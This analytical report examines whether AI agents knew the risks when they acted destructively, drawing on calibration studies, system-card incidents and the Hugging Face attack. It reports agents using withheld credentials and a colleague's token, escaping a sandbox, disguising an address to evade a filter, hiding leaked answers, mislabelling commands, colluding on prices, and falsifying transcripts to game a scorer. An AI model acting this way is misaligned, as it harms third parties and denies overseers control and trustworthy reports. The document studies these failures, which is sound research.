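In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tried to train models to act on the probabilities they state. They used six small Gemma and Qwen models of the sort a company might run on its own hardware. They turned records from 20 public datasets, on subjects such as loans, illness and students dropping out, into 200 short descriptions. They first asked each model five times for the probability of an event, without mentioning any decision. Then they added a choice between acting and holding back, using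 five pairs of costs and eight ways of describing those costs.

Before training, when the models answered without writing out their reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had stated in the same reply. Their probabilities also changed when the prompt included costs, although the evidence was the same. After allowing for random variation, the average shift was between 16 and 24 percentage points.

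The contradictions suggest that the models misapplied the costs. They are also a reason not to read too much into the consistency that Barkan and colleagues found, because a model's decision can evidently contradict the probability stated next to it. Writing out their reasoning helped the larger models a great deal. Three of them then contradicted themselves in only 5% to 8% of decisions, without any training.

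The shifting probabilities suggest a fault in p, but they do not show that the models adjusted their beliefs so that they could go ahead with what they were doing. The study measures how far the probabilities moved, not in which direction, so large costs might have made the models either exaggerate a danger or dismiss it. The models also had no task of their own that a high probability would have interrupted.

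The researchers trained each model on its own earlier probability and the action that this probability and the stated costs implied. After training, the models' estimates shifted less, by 2 to 12 points on average, and the models acted on them more often. The larger models, trained to write out their reasoning, misapplied the costs in fewer than 2% of decisions when the costs came in a familiar form. The improvement carried over well to new subjects but less well to new ways of describing the costs. Models trained to answer directly still contradicted themselves in 16% to 43% of decisions when the costs were described in a way they had not seen in training.

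None of this makes the probabilities more accurate. An agent that sincerely puts the chance of live data at 0.04% would learn from this training to keep that estimate when the stakes are mentioned and to act on it by deleting the volume for $50. The training would still help an investigator, because a reckless choice by a consistent agent would be clearer evidence of a false belief.

### Longer tasks and missing figures

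An agent may also change its estimate as it works. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues had ten models fix faults in real software, with up to 70 tool calls for each of 499 tasks. After every call, they asked the model how likely it was to eventually succeed. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Models that could reason before answering did no better than the rest.

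Part of the reason may be that a model's beliefs change with its own reasoning. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning came before the question. This is evidence that a fresh copy's estimate can differ from the working agent's. It would be better to copy the agent just before it acts, with everything it has written so far, and ask the copy for the probability.

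The most artificial feature of these experiments is that the prompt usually states the cost of each mistake. People who ask an agent to free up storage rarely say what losing their data would cost them. Yamin and colleagues tested how models handle missing costs by replacing one or both with an irrelevant detail. The right response was to give a probability, say which cost was missing, and make no decision. When the untrained models answered directly, they identified what was missing, or correctly noted that nothing was, in only 11% to 43% of cases. Training raised this to 85% for the smallest Gemma model and to at least 93% for the others.

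A model that decides without noticing that the stakes are missing resembles an agent that deletes a volume without finding out what is on it. The agent has no correct figure for L, and may have no figure at all. But the trained models were asked in their prompt which figures they had been given, whereas an agent clearing out old files would have to think of that question itself.

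## Whether models know the risk when they act recklessly

In most of the experiments on stated probabilities, the researchers put the relevant facts in the prompt. An agent at work has to notice a danger itself, and if it does damage, people want to know whether it had noticed. An agent that thought serious harm was likely and went ahead anyway can't be excused for underestimating the risk. After the PocketOS deletion, Crane had only the command and a later explanation as evidence. A developer can also read what a model wrote before it acted, restart the session from that point, and look for signs of the danger in the model's internal computations.

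### A warning to be careful

One incident in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview looks like knowing recklessness, because an early version of the model shut down other users' evaluations despite specific warnings to be careful.

But the warnings don't show that the model expected its command to affect anyone else's work. It may have lost track of the warnings by the time it acted, just as the agents Shen and colleagues tested sometimes lost track of a safety condition.

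Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents while its staff were using the model, nearly all of them with earlier versions. In several, the model obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. In a test where a simulated user asked it to break out of an isolated computer, it did so and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on obscure public websites. Anthropic is fairly confident that in these incidents the model was trying to complete its task by unwanted means and had no unrelated hidden goal. That would rule out one kind of misalignment, but an agent that is only trying to complete its task may still give too little weight to its principal's losses.

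### Restarting sessions just before the damage

Anthropic studied such actions more systematically in Claude Mythos 5, a later model. It collected sessions from its own staff's use of Claude Code in which a Claude model had done something destructive, such as deleting files or changing live databases, without adequate permission or against an explicit instruction. It cut each session off just before the destructive action and had several models continue from there.

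Each model could take up to eight further actions. When it read a file, it got the real file from the original session. When it took any other action, another model, Claude Opus 4.7, made up a plausible response using a long description of the system. Opus 4.7 also scored the results on scales from 0 to 10.

Anthropic had found in earlier experiments that a model is more likely to act destructively when continuing its own sessions than another model's, so it used sessions from several models and averaged the results. Mythos 5 was about as likely as Mythos Preview to act destructively, but its destructive actions tended to affect more, such as a shared database instead of local code. It acted destructively more often and on a larger scale than Claude Opus 4.8, and it more often bypassed safeguards or went beyond the user's request. Such behavior is rare in ordinary use. Anthropic flags 1–2%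 of sessions, which appears to be a share of all sessions and not of the restarted ones.

The judge saw only the models' commands, without their reasoning or comments, so the scores measure what the models did, not whether they knew the risk. But all the models continued from the same transcripts, so Mythos 5 had at least as much information as Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 is also the more capable model, which makes ignorance of the risk a somewhat less plausible explanation for the difference between them.

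But more capable models aren't always more destructive. In a simpler version of the experiment, which sampled only one action from each model, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview was less destructive than the weaker Opus 4.6. A capable model might also be too confident that a drastic command will do only what the model intends, which would be an error about p.

In the simpler experiment, both models acted destructively in fewer than half of the reruns, even from the points where a model had originally done damage. So the original action was often not what the model would usually do with the same information.

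### Reading a model's activations

A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each token it processes. Anthropic interprets these in two main ways. One method looks for "features", recurring patterns that researchers label by examining the texts that activate them most strongly. The other uses an earlier version of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic trained to turn the activations at a single token into a short description of what they represent.

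For Mythos 5, Anthropic trained detectors for worrying patterns such as dishonesty and ran them on transcripts from the model's training. A Claude model sorted the transcripts with the highest scores, and staff reviewed the worst. Another Claude model then read descriptions of the activations in suspicious transcripts, looking for places where the descriptions didn't match Mythos 5's stated reasoning.

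In one test, Mythos 5 was told not to access the internet directly, and a filter blocked its first attempt. It wrote that it would just see whether the network was reachable, then disguised the address to get past the filter. Descriptions of its activations referred to a deliberate trick. In another test, it described an image that wasn't there, and the descriptions of its activations referred to fabrication.

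Anthropic writes in its summary that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions while aware that they are transgressive. The two examples support a weaker claim, since neither involved destroying anything. The search focused on suspicious transcripts, so it can show that such awareness occurs but not how often it accompanies reckless actions.

Anthropic also cautions that the translating model sometimes invents things, so the descriptions can be false. Even an accurate description shows only that the model being studied associates its situation with a concept, not that it is reasoning about that concept or acting on it.

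Checking the descriptions against a second method has had mixed results. When the descriptions suggested that Mythos 5 knew someone would grade its work, separately built detectors tended to indicate the same thing. But when Anthropic used a detector to check whether Mythos Preview recognized tests, the detector's output correlated only weakly with the descriptions. Anthropic trusts a concept more when it recurs across several tokens, which seems sensible.

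If several descriptions in a row mention the same danger, it probably came up in the model's processing, which counts against the explanation that the agent didn't consider the risk. Finding no signal of the danger is weaker evidence that the model didn't consider it, because a method can miss things. For example, Anthropic's search for features did not detect awareness of grading in Mythos 5, but its other two methods did.

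Internal readings can also suggest that a model broke a rule by accident. In one session, an early version of Mythos Preview had been told not to read certain records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer. Anthropic found no worrying features active when the model wrote the search, which suggests an accident. Once the answer appeared, features associated with cheating became active. The model then used the answer without disclosing it, and widened its stated margin of error to avoid suspicion.

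In another case, the readings pointed to a false belief. A user asked Mythos 5 for an exhaustive search, but it stopped after a single query. The descriptions of its activations suggested that it was worried about running out of tokens, although it had 2.43 million left.

### Knowing that an act is forbidden

An agent can know that it is breaking a rule without expecting any harm, because rules forbid many acts that turn out to hurt nobody. So even if an investigator finds evidence inside a model that it represented its act as wrong, the act may have been harmless.

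In an example from Anthropic, Mythos Preview had to make a code change that involved deleting files, but a bug left it without a tool for deleting them. It emptied the files instead, which was a valid solution. While it was considering this, a feature that Anthropic labels "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. The activation is some evidence of how the model represented the act, but it would be a poor guide to how much damage the model expected.

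Breaking a known rule can still be evidence about the weight w, because a principal may mind the breach itself. Suppose that the owner of the storage volume has forbidden any deletion without her approval, and that an unapproved deletion bothers her as much as losing $200, even if no data is lost. Breaking the rule costs her this amount for certain. An agent therefore deletes the volume to gain $50 only if

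$50 > w × ($200 + p × L)

An agent that underestimates the probability of live data by a factor of 50, but has the right stakes and weight, counts the loss as $200 + $40 = $240 and declines to delete the volume. The rule protects the data despite the agent's misjudgment. An agent with the correct probability but a weight of 0.02 counts the loss as 0.02 × ($200 + $2,000) = $44 and deletes the volume.

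If we know that an agent was aware of the rule, a low probability of harm is not enough to excuse the agent. With a weight of 1, it must also have thought that the owner would mind the breach very little (less than $10 in this example) or that she would have waived the rule. Either belief would be a mistake about her wishes, which Christiano's definition allows. The next table shows which mistakes could still explain an agent's action, depending on what it knew.

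| What the agent knew | What could explain the action if w is 1 |
|---|---|
| The act breaks a rule | It expected little harm and thought the principal wouldn't mind the breach |
| Harm is likely | It thought the harm would be minor or easy to undo |
| Harm is likely and would be severe | It overestimated the benefit, or made a slip |

The table's last row includes the benefit because an agent can be wrong about that too. For example, it may think a drastic step is the only way to finish an important task when an easy alternative exists.

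Two of the sessions that Anthropic analyzed belong near the top of the table. In one, a safety check stopped an early version of Mythos Preview from including a dangerous setting in a program. The model acknowledged that the check was right, then planned to have the user add the setting later. Features related to evasion and secrecy were active, but according to the descriptions of its activations, the model regarded leaving the decision to the user as "the right call". Anthropic concludes that the model represented that it was getting around a check, but not that it thought this was wrong. After being blocked a second time, the model wrote the program without the setting.

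In the other session, the model told a user that it lacked the credentials to finish a job, and the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then looked for credentials in places it should not have searched. Its activations suggested that it recognized the search as risky, but Anthropic found no clear evidence that it knew the search was explicitly wrong. Anthropic speculates that the model's desire to accomplish the user's goals outweighed its assessment of the risk. This could mean that w was too low, or that the model overestimated how much the user wanted the job done. The user's reply also gave the model some reason to think it was supposed to have access.

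### Price-fixing with simulated competitors

A judgment about harm is easier to find in tests by Andon Labs, a company that has AI models run simulated vending-machine businesses. It instructed the models to maximize their profits relative to their competitors and told them that after a year it would shut down all but the most profitable. The results appear in the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic notes that they reflect the underlying model, because the extra safeguards in Fable 5 were never triggered.

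In a competition with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices. This was partly because it sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did. But even after accounting for that, it colluded more than twice as often.

Fable 5 described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then pursued it as "market stabilization", with "plausible deniability". The description shows that it knew price-fixing was wrong. Elsewhere, it reasoned that it could skip paying a customer, "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". That was a judgment about stakes, and it was correct, because a simulated customer can't lose money.

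One could therefore argue that Fable 5 gave other people's losses full weight and correctly concluded that there weren't any. This explains the unpaid customer fairly well, but Anthropic also reports that Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even under pressure. The insurer was just as simulated as the customers, so if Fable 5 had fixed prices only because there were no victims, it should have been willing to commit fraud too.

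The test also doesn't measure w as this report defines it. Price-fixing raised the profits of the business that the model worked for, and the losses would have fallen on customers. A real owner might face prosecution, which would count toward L, but an agent could plausibly conclude that the owner of a simulated business would not. The tests give some evidence about the model's regard for rules and strangers, but much less about its regard for its principal.

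The belief that nothing is real is less likely to explain reckless actions in ordinary work. Anthropic examined 465 sessions of its staff using Mythos Preview for programming. Descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it thought it was in a test in only about 0.3% of its turns. The rate might be higher in unusual, high-stakes situations, where a reckless action would matter most.

### Whether thinking about the risk changes the outcome

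Evidence that a model represented a risk doesn't show that the risk affected its choice. Experimenters can test this by strengthening or weakening the representation and seeing whether the model acts differently. Anthropic did this with an early version of Mythos Preview by adding patterns to its activations while the model continued the sessions that had originally led to destruction.

Patterns associated with caution or perfectionism made the model more likely to reason in writing before acting, and less likely to do damage. Patterns associated with frustration and paranoia had the same effect, while those associated with calm and relaxation had the opposite one. Anthropic found the results for emotions somewhat unexpected, and suggests that positive emotions lead the model to act at once, while negative ones lead it to stop and think. More generally, it found that deliberation reduced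 destructive actions, apparently by making the risks more prominent.

Deliberation prevented some destructive actions, which is some of the best evidence against indifference as a general explanation. An indifferent agent with a weight of 0.02 that already has the probability and the stakes right would reach the same answer however long it thought. If deliberation changes the answer, the model had probably underestimated the danger or not considered it. However, deliberation may also remind a model of what its training taught it to refuse, rather than correct an estimate. Indifference could also still explain some of the destructive actions that deliberation didn't prevent.

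Anthropic also adjusted a feature for unsafe and risky code in the session where the model searched for credentials. Weakening the feature made the model continue the job by ordinary means, as if searching for credentials hadn't occurred to it. Strengthening the feature also reduced the searching, because the model now often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused to proceed.

Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the risky idea and the sense that it is bad. In some other sessions, a moderate increase in the feature made the unwanted action more likely, and only a larger one led to refusals. So a model may show clear signs of representing a danger partly because it is considering the dangerous action. The refusals suggest that this model gave the danger some weight, though they could also be a trained reaction to anything that resembles unsafe code.

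### What a model writes before it acts

Most current models can reason in writing before they act. Developers can read this reasoning, which has the advantage of being written before the outcome is known. If an agent writes that deleting a volume has a 2% chance of destroying live data worth $100,000, and then deletes it to gain $50, it is difficult to blame the decision on a wrong probability or wrong stakes.

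Actual reasoning is rarely that explicit. In one automated test, Mythos 5 had to submit a code change, but the usual tool was unavailable for security reasons. The model found another employee's access token and wrote that using it was "ethically questionable". It also noted that the token was available in the environment, questioned whether it should be doing this, and then used the token. This resembles what happened at PocketOS, except that Anthropic has the reasoning that preceded the act. That reasoning shows that the model noticed whose token it was. But it includes only doubt about whether the act was proper, and nothing about how likely or serious any harm would be.

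Written reasoning can also leave out what matters, as when Mythos 5 described its attempt to get past a filter as a check of the network. Reassuring statements therefore deserve less trust than worried ones. An agent that adjusts its beliefs so that it can continue will write, perhaps sincerely, that the volume is surely a test copy, but it has no such incentive to write that the next step is wrong.

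A model's reasoning may also conflict with what it tells people. The UK's AI Security Institute placed models partway through sessions in which an AI had already begun to undermine safety research. It reported to Anthropic that Mythos 5 actively continued in 14% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 4.8. When the earlier part of the session included reasoning, Mythos 5's reasoning did not match its output in 69% of the runs in which it continued, which the institute counts as covert behavior. A model might never encounter such an artificial beginning in real use, but the results suggest that investigators should read a model's reasoning as well as its messages.

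### What a model says afterwards

In an explanation that headlines called a confession, the PocketOS agent admitted to breaking rules but not to expecting harm. It wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Taken at face value, this means the agent underestimated the probability of harm and disregarded or forgot a rule.

There are good reasons to doubt the agent's explanation. The agent already knew what the command had done when it wrote the explanation, and it was answering an angry customer who wanted to know why. It is unclear whether a language model has any access to the causes of its earlier actions beyond the text of the session. If it doesn't, it has to work out a plausible explanation from the log, much as an outsider would.

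One could test how much such a confession adds by giving the log to another model that had no part in the incident and asking it to explain the deletion as if it had done it. If it produces much the same account, the original confession probably contains nothing that wasn't already in the log.

Models also sometimes make excuses that their earlier actions contradict. In one of the sessions that Anthropic reviewed, an early version of Mythos Preview was allowed only to read information but needed something that it could get only by posting a comment. It tried to post one with a command that it falsely labeled a "dry run". After a block stopped the command, the model claimed that the attempt had been an accident, which is hard to believe given the false label. Such cases were very rare, and Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 is usually honest when users ask what it has done, though an honest account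 of its actions may still be wrong about the reasons for them.

An agent's explanation after the fact can show that it knows and understands the rule and can see that its action broke it. The explanation can't show whether the agent had the rule in mind when it acted, or how likely it thought the damage was.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

The most detailed account of agents' motives concerns the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues, two of them from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

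OpenAI had set the agents hacking tasks, some of which were unintentionally impossible. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found a way to communicate with one another. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the code that was supposed to prove success. But they believed that the scoring system would also read their transcripts to check how they had obtained it. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal answers.

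The agents' belief was false. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had not implemented the check, so the agents could have cheated successfully with the codes they already had. The agents were mistaken about the benefit of the attack, not about p or L. This mistake does not excuse them, because OpenAI gained nothing from a falsified score whether or not the check existed.

The agents' reasoning is stronger evidence that they knew they were doing wrong than anything known about the PocketOS agent. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents realized the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they thought helping the group's research into cheating would be useful, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gain information for the others. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on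 the message board at the time quickly joined the attack, but at least one recognized the activity as malicious and declined to take part.

This is strong evidence against an innocent misunderstanding of what OpenAI wanted. It also doesn't fit an agent that simply puts its own task ahead of its principal's losses, since some agents sacrificed their tasks. Part of the behavior resembles what Greenblatt, one of the investigators, calls apparent-success-seeking, because the agents wanted to look as if they had solved tasks they knew were impossible. But an agent can know that an attack is unethical without having estimated the damage, and most of the damage here fell on Hugging Face rather than on the agents' principal.

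The evidence is also open to doubt because the agents had a strong interest in falsifying their transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts examined contained some falsified commands, though only on a small scale. The agents' written reasoning is more credible than the record of commands, because they didn't seem interested in altering it and, as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, were trying to fool the automated scorer and not human readers.

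But no human could read all of it in the time available, so the investigators relied on AI models to analyze it, chiefly GPT-5.6 Sol, which was one of the models involved in the attack, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). The investigators noticed no specific cases of Sol lying, but weren't confident that they would have. Wijk told reporters that the AI analysis was often "very credulous" towards the agents' reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. A credulous model would tend to accept the agents' justifications, such as the wish to help peers, but is less likely to have invented their admissions that they were acting unethically.

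METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations into the motives behind serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wants them to be able to run the models involved and analyze the training data. With that access, an investigator could restart an agent at the moment it found the message board and tell it that nobody would check how it had obtained its code. If the agent then did not join the attack on Hugging Face, its mistake about the scorer would explain why it had joined before, but not why it was willing to cheat or to attack another company. To learn whether the agent had underestimated the harm, the investigator would have to tell another copy what the attack would do to Hugging Face and see whether it still joined.
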